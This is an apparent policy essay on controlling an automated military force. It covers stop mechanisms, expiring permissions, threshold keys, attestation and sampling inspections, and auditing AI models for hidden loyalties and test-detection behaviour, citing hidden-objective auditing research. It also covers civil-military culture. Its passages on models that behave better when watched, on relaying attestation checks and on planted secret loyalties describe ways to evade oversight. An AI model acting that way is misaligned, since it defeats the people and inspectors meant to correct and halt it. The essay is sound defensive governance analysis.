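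An appeals court could still suspend the order, as the Ninth Circuit did in Los Angeles. The statute should require the machines to stay out of the square until the appeal is over. If protesters started looting the supplies, the police would have to handle it.

### Invasions and armed coups

A force that can't operate at home can't repel an invasion or stop an armed coup. If the country has replaced its soldiers with machines, a few hundred gunmen could take the capital while the machines stayed locked in their depots. Kavanaugh's opinion describes a smaller emergency, in which a mob threatens to storm a federal courthouse in Philadelphia, the police are outnumbered and regular troops can't get there in time. He thought the majority's reading would probably stop the president from calling up the Guard under section 12406 even then.

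One response is to limit what the machines may fight at home without a code. They could shoot down missiles and drones anywhere, engage armoured vehicles that cross the border, and block other military machines that move on the capital without valid authority. Most of an invading army is easy to recognise, so this would deal with much of the problem. It would work less well against soldiers who arrive in civilian clothes or a coup by men with rifles.

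Another reply is to make the force quick to unlock. A judge and a legislative leader could do it within an hour if they were alive and reachable. The German constitution has a useful model for when they aren't. If an armed attack has begun and the responsible bodies can't act at once, the state of defence counts as declared from the moment the attack started. The machines could unlock in the same way, but this would depend on someone reporting an attack, and a president planning a self-coup could stage one at the border.

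The country could also keep human troops and police for use at home. They cost more than machines, but they can talk to a crowd and refuse an order to fire on it. On their own, they would probably lose to a plotter who had captured part of the automated force, so they would need the machines still under lawful control to hold off the captured ones.

The right mix depends on geography. The United States could lock its ground machines across most of its interior and still defend itself almost as well against an invader. Estonia's capital is only about 200 km from the Russian border, so Estonia would have to rely much more on rules about targets and on fast release. Neither approach would help much at Kavanaugh's courthouse, where the attackers are civilians on foot, so a government that replaces its soldiers with machines still needs enough people to guard such a building.

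## Stopping the force in an emergency

Suppose a faulty update makes an army's drones mistake ambulances for rocket launchers. Their orders are valid and they are inside their permitted area, so limits on orders and location won't stop them, and a person has to stop them manually. That person needs stop orders of different scope, so that an officer can, for example, make one battery stop tracking a friendly aircraft without switching off the country's air defences.

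| Act | Example | How soon the machines can resume |
|---|---|---|
| Halt one engagement | A battery stops tracking a friendly aircraft | Seconds |
| Recall a mission | 40 drones turn back before they reach the border | Hours, after refuelling |
| Stand down the force | All 10,000 machines stop operating and enter a safe state | Hours, with new orders |
| Destroy or disable | A captured drone erases its keys | After a depot repair, or never |

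The safe state depends on the machine. A ground robot can brake and lock its weapon, though it may then block a road or be stuck where the enemy can capture it. A ship may drift onto rocks if it shuts down completely, so it should leave the shipping lanes and hold its position with its lights, pumps and collision avoidance running. An aircraft has to keep flying until it can land, so it should lock its weapons and head for a runway it has enough fuel to reach. Some cruise missiles can circle or take a new target, but a ballistic missile in flight has no safe state because it can only continue or break up. Every machine that survives should keep a radio receiver on, or nobody will be able to restart it.

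### Rockets, bombers and missiles

Rocket ranges have the most experience in stopping machines remotely. The FAA, the American aviation regulator, defines a flight safety system as one that ends a dangerous flight in a controlled way, either by breaking up the vehicle or by a gentler method such as cutting its thrust so that it can land. The Range Commanders Council's *319 25 FTS Commonality*, a June 2025 standard for the major American test ranges, sets the rules for the flight termination system, the part that ends the flight.

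Range safety staff operate a rocket's flight termination system, and the launch team can't activate it without their approval. This keeps the decision away from the people who most want the flight to continue. The receiver must get a command to arm before it will accept a command to terminate, and termination can't be undone. The system has its own power supply, so a failure elsewhere in the rocket can't disable it. Most ranges accept a delay of up to a quarter of a second between command and action.

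A range officer may have only 2.5 seconds to interpret the data and decide, according to Mobility Engineering Technology's *A Better Backup Plan for the Unthinkable*. Onboard computers can decide faster, and the magazine reported that every vehicle launching from a federal range would need one from 2025. The Range Commanders Council's more cautious standard lets a computer replace the radio command only with specific approval for each mission, vehicle and range, and requires at least two independent sources of tracking data. A drone could use the same method to stop itself if it strays outside its permitted area.

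A stop signal that isn't properly authenticated can bring down the wrong aircraft. On 29 March 1999 a Global Hawk, a large American surveillance drone, rolled onto its back over California, dived and crashed. Time's *The Pentagon Capers* says a second team, more than 100 miles away, had been trying out the termination command for another Global Hawk test. The drone in the air received the command and had no way to detect that it came from the wrong station. FlightGlobal put the loss at $45 million and reported that the two test ranges involved did not have to coordinate their radio frequencies in daily operations.

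The standard equipment responded to a simple sequence of three tones. The crash, and another accidental termination in 2001, led the ranges to develop encrypted commands (Tow, 2011, *Advanced Command Destruct System (ACDS) Enhanced Flight Termination System (EFTS)*). The first flight with production equipment took place in July 2010, more than eleven years after the crash.

Starting in the late 1950s, American bombers that took off on a warning flew to a set point outside Soviet territory and turned back unless they received a coded order to continue. Strategic Air Command called this positive control. A bomber with a broken radio would come home, whereas under a system that relied on a recall signal it would have flown on to its target. Once a crew had accepted the order to attack, though, they would turn back only if they received an authenticated recall message. Positive control also gave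 the Soviet Union a reason to jam the attack order, so the air force kept a few missiles that carried radio transmitters instead of warheads and could broadcast the order from high altitude.

Nobody can recall a nuclear ballistic missile after launch, though the obstacle is only partly technical. Test missiles carry termination systems, and in November 2023 range staff destroyed an unarmed Minuteman III over the Pacific when its flight went wrong. Armed Minutemen carry no such system. The usual argument against fitting one is that an enemy who learned the code could destroy the missiles in flight. The physicist Sherman Frankel argued in 1990 that protection against a mistaken or unauthorized launch was worth that risk. In an automated force, the argument against a termination system is weaker for drones that fly every day, because accidents will be far more frequent, and stronger for a reserve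 that the country would use only if its survival were at stake.

### A signal that must arrive, or permission that runs out

Suppose that each machine listens for the stop signal on three independent channels, such as a satellite link, a long-range radio and a relay through neighbouring machines, and that each channel works 90% of the time. The chance that all three fail is 0.1³, so the signal reaches a given machine 99.9% of the time. Launch ranges require the same reliability of the termination system on a single rocket, but in a force of 10,000 machines it would leave about ten running.

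If there is also a 1% chance that one cause, such as a deep valley or a failed antenna cable, blocks all three channels to a machine, the expected number of machines still running rises from ten to about 110. A repeated signal can reach machines that missed the first one because of static, but not a machine parked in a tunnel. Each machine should therefore confirm that it has stopped, so that the commander at least knows which ones haven't.

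A machine that has lost its communication links can't receive a stop order. In August 2011, the controller of a Global Hawk drone over Afghanistan lost every link to it. The drone flew on until ordinary turbulence threw it out of control and it fell from 51,000 feet, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Questions Remain over Cause of Global Hawk Crash* reports. It was an unarmed communications relay and hit uninhabited ground.

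Authorization to attack can be set to expire unless it is renewed. With a one-hour limit, the ten machines that missed the stop signal will also miss the renewals and stop attacking within the hour. Similarly, a rocket on a test range can carry a timer that ends the flight if the command link is lost for too long. In newer receivers, a single valid command resets the timer.

The AI company OpenAI has built something similar for its data centres. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a research job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The system works more like an expiring permission than a stop signal. When someone marks a job as stopped, nothing happens until the job next asks the model for output. The software that runs the model then checks whether the job still has permission, and refuses the request. The delay of up to 35 seconds comes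 from a cache, a temporary store in the permission check, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), and OpenAI wants to shorten the delay until stops are immediate. If Control Room breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, every request fails until it is restored.

Stopping software is much easier in a data centre than on a battlefield. Every job in a data centre depends on the company's own computers for its next piece of output, no enemy is jamming the cables, and stopping a job doesn't make an aircraft crash. A drone that carries its own chips can keep operating without outside computers. An army could keep the ability to cut its drones off by running their software in a distant data centre, but they would then be useless whenever the link failed.

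Expiry has the same problem in a milder form, since jamming can block the renewals. A shorter limit stops a cut-off machine sooner, but it also lets an enemy stop the machine with a shorter period of jamming. Suppose the lengths of interruptions are exponentially distributed with a mean of 20 minutes. About 61% of them would outlast a ten-minute expiry, 5% would outlast an hour, and almost none would outlast six hours. An hour looks like a reasonable choice against accidental interference, but an enemy who knows the limit will jam for longer than that.

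The best defence against jamming is to make expiry remove only some of a machine's permissions. After an hour without renewal, it could lose permission to attack but still defend itself and head for base, where it can renew its permissions over a cable. After a day it could park and lock its weapons. Missile defence, with its much longer limit, would carry on. Jamming would then stop an offensive but not open the country to attack. Most armies could tolerate that, though it would be bad for one in the middle of a battle. Letting the machines attack the jammer, which reveals its position by transmitting, would also help, but the enemy could protect a jammer by putting it on a hospital roof.

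False alarms are easier to reduce. The ranges' standard allows two receivers to be connected so that a lost link ends the flight only if both have lost it. If each receiver wrongly reports a lost link on 1% of missions, independently of the other, both do so on 0.01%. However, a faulty receiver that always reports a good link can keep the timer from working.

Expiry also does not stop a commander who keeps renewing an unlawful operation, so someone else still needs to be able to order the force to stop.

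### Who may stop it

Liang reports that the Senate committee's draft defence bill would require autonomous weapons to have methods for intervention or termination and fail-safes for manual control. An army that met those requirements would still have to decide who has the authority to order a stop.

A common principle for dangerous machinery is that starting it should require many people and stopping it only a few. This suits most attacks, because an attack stopped by mistake can usually be restarted, but deaths from a mistaken attack can't be undone. The simplest version would let any one of the five key holders who approve major operations stop the force. If each holder is 90% likely to be reachable and 10% likely to be corruptible, as assumed for approvals, at least one would almost always be available, but a plotter would have a 41% chance of corrupting at least one. Requiring two holders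 would cut that chance to 8%, and two would still almost always be reachable.

A plotter who controlled a small part of the force could use this power to send a validly signed order that stands down the loyal machines first. Machines that have been tampered with won't carry out the order, so even one addressed to the whole force stops only the machines that still obey. Something similar happened in Turkey on 15 July 2016. After a warning that evening, the chief of the general staff, who was not part of the plot, sensibly grounded military aircraft across the country to prevent a coup. Pilots who belonged to the plot took off anyway, and aircraft bombed the parliament that night.

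A stand-down should therefore be partial by default. It should end attacks abroad and operations at home, but the machines should keep shooting down missiles and blocking other military machines that move on the capital without valid authority. But a fault in the blocking rule could make the machines fight one another, and an ordinary halt wouldn't stop them. Shutting off the blocking as well would take more signatures, and people might die before enough were gathered.

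Letting one person halt the force is safer if a second person must quickly confirm the halt. One holder's halt could take effect at once and lapse after 15 minutes unless a holder from another institution confirmed it. After it lapsed, the machines would wait for a new order instead of resuming the attack, since the people in the target area may have changed. Each holder could issue only one unconfirmed halt a day, so that a corrupt holder couldn't keep repeating it. Fifteen minutes might still be long enough for a column to reach the parliament, which is another reason to leave the blocking rule on.

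Defensive systems need different rules for stopping, because turning off all missile defences for 15 minutes could lose a war. But somebody must be able to stop a single mistaken shot. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. The officer in charge of a battery should be able to halt a single engagement without anyone else's approval, while standing down the whole system should require as many signatures as going to war.

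| Act | Who could order it |
|---|---|
| Halt one engagement, including a defensive one | The commander on duty, or an independent safety officer |
| Recall a mission | The commander who sent it, a superior, or two of the five key holders |
| Stop all attacks abroad and operations at home | The president, or one key holder for 15 minutes and two for longer |
| Stand down missile defence or the blocking rule | President and three of five |
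| Disable machines | The commander for a captured machine; president and four of five for a larger group |

The safety officer is the military version of the range safety staff. This person would work for an inspectorate outside the operational command, watch missions as they happen, and have a key that can stop machines but not send them anywhere. The supplier should have no stop key.

Disabling the machines requires the most signatures because it is the hardest action to undo. If restoring one machine takes a technician two hours, 100 technicians working around the clock would need more than eight days to restore all 10,000. If each group of 100 machines had its own disabling key, one stolen key could disable at most 1% of the force.

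### Testing the halt without giving it away

A halt that has never been tested may not work, but a full test shows an enemy how long the force takes to stop and where the machines go afterwards. The country's army is also idle during the test.

Much of the testing can happen indoors. The ranges' standard requires fail-safe circuits to accept injected faults, so testers can simulate a lost link and check that the timer runs. Tow describes open-loop and closed-loop tests of the whole command path, from the officer's panel to the receiver. In a closed-loop test the signal usually travels by cable, so nobody outside can record it. An army could test most of its machines this way in their hangars.

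Some tests still have to use the radio. The headquarters could broadcast encrypted messages of equal length every minute, nearly all of them meaningless, so that an eavesdropper can't tell which one was a halt. A new serial number in each message would prevent an enemy from recording a halt and replaying it. Each test should stop a small random sample of machines at a time when a pause looks routine, such as between patrols. Nothing should identify the halt as a drill until the machines have stopped, since AI models sometimes behave better when they recognise a test. For the same reason, the halt should run in ordinary code that the model can't override.

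If 2% of the force would ignore the signal, a sample of 150 machines has a 95% chance of including at least one that does. Showing with the same confidence that fewer than one in 1,000 would ignore it takes about 3,000 tests without a failure, or 50 weeks at 60 machines a week. A software update that touches the halt code restarts the count, so an army that changes that code every month will never reach 3,000. The ranges avoid the problem by treating a system as reliable enough if its design, parts and tests follow the standard. This works for a design that changes slowly under strict control, but much less well for software that changes constantly.

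Inspectors should check the results of these tests and what has happened to the equipment between them. Slower confirmations from the machines may mean that new software is delaying the halt. The ranges' standard provides for a plug or jumper that permanently deactivates the fail-safe, and it requires telemetry to report a bypass. On an army's machines, a growing number of bypasses would mean that technicians found the halt a nuisance. Other warning signs are exemptions that never end and an expiry time gradually extended from an hour to a week because commanders complained about jamming. The Senate committee's draft would create a repository for system failures and near misses, and it should include failed halts.

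Equipment tests won't reveal every reason an emergency stop could fail. Even if the radios work perfectly, there may be nobody to order a stop if the safety officer's post has been vacant for months, and people may be afraid to order one if the army dismissed the last person who stopped an operation by mistake.

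## Giving legislatures, courts and inspectors the means to examine the systems

A defence ministry can tell parliament that its drones run approved software, reject unlawful orders and stop when told to. Parliament can't know whether this is true unless someone who doesn't work for the ministry can examine the drones. That inspector has to establish four things:

- the machines in the field run the model and code that the release procedure approved
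- the offices, keys and forbidden acts listed in that code match the law
- the model has no hidden loyalty
- the command record includes every order and every shot

A tamper-evident log can't reveal an order that was never entered in it, so the inspector has to compare the log with counts kept by other people. If the log shows 412 missiles fired and the depots are 415 short, three missiles are unaccounted for. Flight hours, battery charges and radio traffic allow similar checks.

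### Who inspects armed forces now

The US Defense Department's inspector general can subpoena documents and audit most of the department's work, but is part of the department. The secretary of defense can block an audit that needs access to sensitive operational plans or intelligence, and must then give Congress reasons. An audit of who commands an automated force would probably need access to both the plans and the intelligence.

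On 24 January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general by email, including the Defense Department's, Robert Storch. The law required him to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons for each dismissal, and he gave neither. Eight of them sued. In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes ruled that the president had broken the law, but she didn't reinstate them, because he could give notice and dismiss them again a month later.

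The Government Accountability Office (GAO) is safer from the president because it works for Congress and its head serves a 15-year term. It can demand records from departments and sue for them. But when it sued in 2002 for records of Vice President Cheney's energy task force, a judge dismissed the case.

Congress created the Pentagon's operational test office in 1983 because many members distrusted the services' tests of their own weapons. A major weapon can't go into full production until the office's director has reported to Congress on the weapon's tests. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Hegseth cut the office's staff to 46, about half its previous size. The Pentagon's budget request for 2027 would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, Liang reports.

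Germany's Parliamentary Commissioner for the Armed Forces, whom the Bundestag elects for five years, can visit any unit without warning and demand files from the ministry. Soldiers can write to the commissioner without going through their superiors. The office learns about many problems from these letters, but it would receive few of them from a force with few soldiers.

Norway's EOS Committee, which oversees the intelligence and security services, is a good model for inspecting automated military systems. Parliament elects its seven members, none of whom may be sitting legislators. The committee can enter the services' premises and search their computer systems itself, without waiting for a complaint.

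| Body | Independence from the executive | What it can force |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Department inspector general | Weak: the president can dismiss the holder | Documents, but no change in conduct |
| GAO | Strong: works for Congress | Little if a department refuses and courts won't help |
| Operational test office | Weak: the president appoints the director, the secretary sets the staff | A delay in full production |
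| German commissioner | Strong: the Bundestag elects the holder | Access, but no change in conduct |
| EOS Committee | Strong: parliament elects the members | Access; it can also ask a court to stop some unlawful surveillance |

None of these bodies can stop a weapon that is already in service.

### What the Senate committee proposed

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee set out to regulate autonomous weapons and military AI for the first time, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026). It put the rules into the annual defence bill, which it approved by 18 votes to 9, as Breaking Defense (2026) reported. The text, reproduced in Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), covers lethal autonomous weapons and AI that helps to validate or engage targets. Its main requirements are that:

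- operators can supervise a weapon during its mission, with enough information about its status and decision logic to understand it
- commanders or operators can intervene or end the use of force at any stage
- people can take manual control if an enemy jams, deceives or attacks the system
- the system keeps records of target selection, decision logic and operators' actions that allow a review after the attack
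- the operational test director ensures that the system works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, with testers looking for unexpected behaviour
- the department keeps a central repository of failures and near misses, including cases where a system selected a target its commander didn't intend, even if it never fired

The draft also bans using AI for the decision to launch a nuclear weapon, for lethal force without appropriate human judgment, and for tracking people in the United States beyond what the law allows. It would let operators report concerns about a system without fear of reprisal. A separate section requires an "identifiable human chain of command" and reviews that can establish who was responsible for each use of force.

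The section on procurement is probably the most useful one for an inspector. Contractors would have to list every AI model they supply, with its origin and lineage, training datasets, references for checking its integrity, and a history of who changed what and why. They would have to produce an updated list within 48 hours of a request.

The bill's weapons rules have large gaps. They require supervision, intervention and manual control only "when appropriate given system design", so a company could design a weapon that nobody can recall and argue that the rule doesn't apply. Liang describes the bill as codifying the Pentagon's existing review, but it is looser in one respect. The current directive requires three senior officials to approve most new autonomous weapons, while the bill text on Bill Sponsor has a single official, whom the secretary can choose, verify the system after consulting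 the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs.

Each verification lasts three years and covers any "substantially similar" variant. A force that updates its software every week would run about 156 versions in that time. The bill requires tests of later changes, but the test director, with half the former staff, would have to judge which ones need a full retest. The bill also exempts unarmed platforms and some defensive systems, as the directive does. The department keeps the records and the repository, while Congress gets an annual report.

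The House's rules are much shorter. They would give the Pentagon a year to update its policy, and the update would have to include procedures for identifying who authorized, supervised and ended each use of force (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026, *The NDAA*). A text from the House Armed Services Committee would also allow regional test hubs and expand trials of near real-time monitoring of weapon systems.

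The defence act for 2026 requires the Pentagon to assess its major AI systems by January 2028, but Basumallik and colleagues point out that "major" means at least 500 users a year. The software that commands a fully automated force might have only 40 users, so the requirement might not cover the system that most needs inspection.

The House passed its bill by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July. Most Democrats opposed it because of the Iran war, and Senate Democrats had blocked their chamber's version for the same reason (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). According to the watchdog group POGO (2026), the vote to take up the Senate bill failed 50–46, and in September negotiators were preparing to work from the House bill and the committee's text. On 4 December the final package was due within days, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell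 Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Neither version of the autonomous-weapons rules was law by then, and the negotiators might still drop both.

### Checking 10,000 machines

Reading the software off a drone and comparing its hash with the approved one sounds easy, but the drone's own software usually does the reading. If someone has altered that software, it can return the right hash anyway. Hardware attestation avoids this with a separate security chip. As the drone starts up, the same unalterable program that checks signatures also hashes each piece of software before it runs. The chip links these hashes into a running value, much as the command record links its entries:

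rₙ = H(rₙ₋₁, H(softwareₙ))

No software can set this value directly, so only the approved pieces in the approved order produce the approved result. The inspector then sends the chip a new random number, and the chip signs that number together with its final value, using a key that never leaves the chip. The random number prevents anyone from replaying an old answer.

An altered drone could still pass the inspector's question to an unaltered one and return its answer. To prevent this, the inspector needs a list of which chip belongs in which drone and has to connect by cable with the radios off. Someone with a workshop can also attack the chip itself. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract attestation keys from Intel server processors. Attestation is therefore better at revealing tampering by a distant hacker than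 by the ministry, which owns the drones and the workshops, so inspectors should also take a few machines apart.

They don't need to check every machine. If someone has altered 1% of a large force, the chance that n random checks find at least one altered machine is

P = 1 − 0.99ⁿ

which reaches 95% at n = 299. The number is almost the same for 10,000 machines as for a million. If each check catches only half of the alterations, the inspectors need 598.

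A plotter may need to alter fewer than 1% of the machines. If 20 of 10,000 were altered, 299 random checks would have only about a 45% chance of finding one. But those 20 would be most useful to him near the capital. If basing rules keep all but 400 machines more than a day from the capital, and all 20 are among those 400, 59 random checks within that group would have a 95% chance of finding one. Inspectors should therefore check more machines in the places where altered ones would be most dangerous, and draw the serial numbers themselves on the day. A machine that the ministry can't produce should count as a failure, even if the ministry says it is under repair.

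These calculations apply only to machines that someone altered after the software was approved. If the approved model itself has a hidden loyalty, all 10,000 machines will have the correct hash, so inspectors have to examine the model rather than check more machines.

### Looking for a hidden loyalty

Scheduled tests can fail badly when the designer of a system expects them. Volkswagen sold millions of diesel cars with software that detected the official emissions test, partly from the movement of the steering wheel, and fully controlled emissions only while the test was under way. Researchers at West Virginia University helped expose this by measuring the cars' emissions on ordinary roads with portable equipment.

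Inspectors of an automated force could take drones from a base without warning, lock their weapons, and feed them sensor recordings from real missions. They could then send three orders through the usual channel: one from a commander who left last month, one that expired an hour ago, and one to close the roads around legislators' homes. Ordinary code should reject the first two, so accepting either would prove a fault. The third tests the model's judgment, and a single correct refusal would prove very little. None of these tests would detect a hidden loyalty triggered only by a secret phrase.

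Inspectors with access to the training data can also search it for politicians' names, particular dates, or orders that the examples treat as exempt from the law. This works best against a careless plotter, because a model can learn a preference from data that never mentions it.

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, tested how well auditors could uncover a model's hidden aim. They trained a model to exploit errors in the automated scoring used in its training, and to conceal that aim. They had invented 52 such errors, including a preference for chocolate in recipes, and taught the model about them through fake documents. Four teams who didn't know the aim had three days to investigate. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data all found it. The fourth, which could only question the model, did not.

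Four teams are too few to estimate a detection rate, but the difference in access matters for military contracts. If a supplier only lets the army send questions to its model, the army's inspectors have no more access than the fourth team had.

Researchers have since automated much of this work. In July 2025 Anthropic reported that an AI investigator found the root cause of the same model's behaviour in 13% of attempts, and in 42% when another system combined the findings of many parallel investigations. Sheshadri and colleagues (2026) built *AuditBench*, a set of 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, including secret loyalty to a country. The difficulty of auditing depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Models that had learned it from examples were harder to audit than those that had learned it from documents, and extra training against confessing made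 auditing harder still.

In all these experiments, somebody had planted a behaviour for the auditors to find. Military inspectors won't know whether a model has a hidden behaviour, and they could miss one that does or wrongly flag a clean one. An inspectorate could measure both errors by having a trusted laboratory regularly send it a mixture of clean and doctored models. A good score would show only that the inspectors can find the kinds of loyalty that the laboratory thought of planting.

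### Secrecy, borrowed tools and ignored findings

Ministries have good reasons to keep targeting software secret, but secrecy can also hide their mistakes. In 1948 an American bomber crashed while testing secret equipment, and the widows of three civilians on board sued. The air force refused to hand over its accident report, and in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953) the Supreme Court accepted the refusal without reading the report. The report, which became public decades later, described poor maintenance and revealed little about the equipment. A judge deciding whether a drone followed an unlawful order should at least see the evidence in private, with a technical expert the court chooses.

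Inspectors can also work under limits that protect secrets. At some uranium enrichment plants, international inspectors can enter the sensitive halls at about two hours' notice, along agreed routes that protect the centrifuge designs. Inspectors of a drone force could run their tests in a sealed room and take out only the results.

Legislatures, courts and inspectors should bring their own computers to examine the systems. When US Senate staff investigated the CIA's interrogation programme, the agency made them read its documents on a network it had set up in its own building. In 2010 CIA personnel removed hundreds of documents that the staff had already received. In 2014 the agency's inspector general found that five employees had improperly gained access to the Senate's side of the network.

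Inspectors who rely on the builder's software to read a model's hash take the same risk. One remedy comes from research on nuclear disarmament, where neither side trusts the other's instruments. The ministry and the inspectorate could agree on a design for a reading device and make ten copies. The inspectors would choose five at random to take apart and use the rest. If the ministry had rigged five of the ten, the chance that all five dismantled devices were clean would be 1 in 252. A single rigged device would escape being dismantled half the time, but would then spoil only about a fifth of the checks.

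Faults may go unfixed even after inspectors find them. The GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018) described a programme that had corrected only one of 20 weaknesses found in an earlier assessment. In another case, a two-person test team broke into a weapon system in an hour and had full control within a day. Some officials dismissed test results as unrealistic.

People inside a programme may be the first to notice that a ministry has buried a finding. The US Senate Armed Services Committee wants the head of the GAO to study the Pentagon's protections for whistleblowers and its use of nondisclosure agreements. A legislature's minority also needs a way to act, because the majority may not want to embarrass its own government. In Germany, a quarter of the members of the Bundestag's defence committee can force the committee to investigate.

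An automated force also allows a stronger remedy. The inspectorate's signature on each software version could lapse if the ministry hasn't fixed or rebutted a serious finding within 30 days. Machines running that version would then lose permission for attacks abroad and operations at home, but they would still shoot down missiles. A corrupt inspectorate could use this to cripple an army during a war, so a court should be able to restore the permission for a few weeks while it examines the finding. The court would need its own expert, because the ministry's engineers and the inspectors would both be parties to the dispute.

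## Whether technical safeguards can stand in for a loyal military culture

Inspectors, key holders and judges can restrain an automated force only if they are willing to use their powers. In human armies that willingness comes largely from culture, meaning what soldiers think they owe the state and what they expect their comrades to do.

The political scientist Samuel Huntington gave one classic account of a loyal military culture in *The Soldier and the State* (1957). Under what he called objective control, civilians decide when and why to fight and leave operations to the officers, who stay out of politics in return. Roughly, these officers obey because obedience is part of their profession. *Paradoxes of Professionalism* (Brooks 2020) explains that Huntington counted only officers as members of the profession and wanted them to live apart from civilian society. *A Primer on US Civil–Military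 Relations for National Security Practitioners* (Blankshain 2020) describes how the sociologist Morris Janowitz also relied on professionalism, but thought that the military should change with society's values. In his account, officers obey roughly because they are still citizens.

Little of Huntington's account applies to a force with few members. The officers he described set their own entry standards and enforced their own ethic over long careers. In an automated force, much of the expertise in fighting would belong to engineers, many of them at private companies, who share no academy or code of conduct. His rule that officers stay out of politics is also risky, because an officer who has learned to ignore politics may not notice that an order to guard parliament has come the night before a vote.

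Automation also weakens the link between the military and society that Janowitz described. In 1976, about one American in a hundred was on active duty. If 5,000 people ran today's force, it would be one in nearly 70,000. A president could personally choose many of those 5,000, but nobody could vet two million soldiers that carefully. Suppose that 5% of people would report an unlawful plan. Among 60 staff hired without regard to politics, there is a 95% chance that at least one would report it. If the president picks the 60 from a group in which only 0.5% would, the chance falls to 26%.

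### Somebody can always change the safeguard

Sceptics argue that technology can't replace loyalty because for every safeguard there is someone who can remove it. The people who approve software releases can delete the signature check. A court can forbid that, but someone then has to enforce the ruling against a president who ignores it. The safeguard therefore still depends on the loyalty of the people who approve the software and enforce the ruling. By Blair's account, the people in charge of the lock on the Minuteman missiles made it useless by setting its code to eight zeros.

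Forethought replies that a leader can't remove some safeguards without other people's cooperation. Others become harder to abolish once they work efficiently and people accept the reasons for them. Leaders who don't know who will hold power next also have a reason to support safeguards. Even a safeguard that a determined leader eventually removes can make the attempt visible and delay it.

Threshold authorization shows what is right in both arguments. The 0.9% figure for capturing a three-of-five group is based on a plotter having a 10% chance of corrupting each key holder. If that chance is 30%, he has a 16% chance of getting three signatures, and at 50% the rule protects no better than a single key. At 70% he succeeds 84% of the time, so a single key would be safer. The rule therefore improves on a single key only when each key holder is more likely to refuse the plotter than to help him.

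Visibility and delay also depend on people. President Trump's dismissal of the inspectors general was public immediately, but the judge who found it unlawful didn't reinstate them. By contrast, the government obeyed the court that blocked the National Guard deployment in Chicago. The sceptics are right that safeguards can't stop a leader whom nobody will oppose, but safeguards can make a small amount of loyalty much more effective against a leader who needs reluctant colleagues or fears exposure.

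### Schlesinger in 1974 and Milley in 2021

Two American officials are supposed to have restrained a president by going beyond the formal rules. One was Defense Secretary James Schlesinger. He later said that in August 1974, when President Nixon was about to resign over Watergate, he had told the military to send him any White House order that had not come through him, and not to act on it. *Two Presidents, Three Secretaries of Defense*, an official Department of Defense history, recounts that newspapers reported the instruction two weeks after Nixon left. President Ford was stunned to learn that Schlesinger himself had told reporters about it over lunch. Ford called it "inexcusable" for a defense secretary to suggest that commanders might take part in something illegal.

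It is unclear whether Schlesinger gave the instruction. History News Network's *The Fast One James Schlesinger Pulled on the Media* argues that no document or other official supports his story. On 8 August the chairman of the Joint Chiefs asked commanders to be more vigilant, and the messages sent in Schlesinger's name the next day were routine expressions of loyalty to Ford, though one general found Schlesinger's message insulting. Troy (2017), in *The Most Patriotic Act of Treason in American History?*, replies that nobody would write down such an order, and that most historians believe Schlesinger. Troy's explanation for the lack of documents is fair, but the evidence for the instruction still comes mainly from Schlesinger, and Nixon is not known to have given any order that would have tested it.

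The actions of General Mark Milley, who chaired the Joint Chiefs in January 2021, are better documented. On 8 January, two days after a mob attacked the Capitol, House Speaker Nancy Pelosi called him to ask about President Trump's ability to launch nuclear weapons. In *General Milley's 8 January phone call with Speaker Pelosi*, a memorandum for Congress, Milley (2021) wrote that he told her the president alone can order a launch but doesn't carry it out alone. He then reviewed the procedures with senior officers and told the acting defense secretary about Pelosi's call. He denied trying to put himself in the chain of command, which doesn't include the chairman, but said he was in the "chain of communication" that carries the president's orders.

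Bob Woodward and Robert Costa's book *Peril* gave a more dramatic version, in which Milley told the officers that he had to be involved in any launch, according to PolitiFact. The book also described two calls to his Chinese counterpart as secret and claimed he had promised to warn China of an attack, according to DW's *US General defends calls with Chinese military*. Milley testified that the defense secretary had directed the October 2020 call and that China had requested the January call. Eight people sat in on the first call and eleven on the second, ABC News' *Top general defends calls to China* (2021) reports.

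The meeting and the calls therefore took place, and the dispute is over what Milley meant by them. Defense Department guidelines include the chairman in the discussion before a nuclear strike (Greenberg and Jacobson, 2021, *Did Gen. Mark Milley overstep on nuclear launch meeting, call to China?*). It was within Milley's job to remind officers of that role, but telling them to ignore an order he had not approved would have given him a veto that no law provides.

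In January 2025 Defense Secretary Hegseth withdrew Milley's bodyguards and security clearance and ordered a review that could lead to his demotion, the Los Angeles Times (2025) reported. Michigan Public quoted Hegseth's chief of staff as saying that undermining the chain of command was "corrosive to our national security". That is a serious charge, whatever Milley did. A general who decides for himself that a president is unfit takes over a judgment that the Twenty-fifth Amendment gives to the vice president, the cabinet and Congress. The next general could use the same reasoning against a president who wants to end a war. Schlesinger was at least a civilian in the chain of command, but he had no right to block a president's lawful order either.

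Both men had influence because orders passed through people they could talk to. In an automated force, software would carry the orders, and a private word with the watch officer would change nothing. A law requiring the defense secretary's signature on domestic operations would do openly part of what Schlesinger said he had done in private. Voters could debate the law beforehand, and it would bind every president equally. But it would cover only situations legislators had foreseen, and the president could still replace the secretary.

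### How fast a culture can change

In February 2025 the Trump administration dismissed the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, the head of the navy and the air force's second-ranking officer. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also removed the top lawyers of the army and the air force. Maurer (2025), in *JAGs Alone Can't Defend Rule of Law*, includes the navy's top lawyer among those removed. Hegseth said he didn't want the lawyers to be "roadblocks to orders that are given by a commander in chief", according to *'People Are Very Scared'* (2025).

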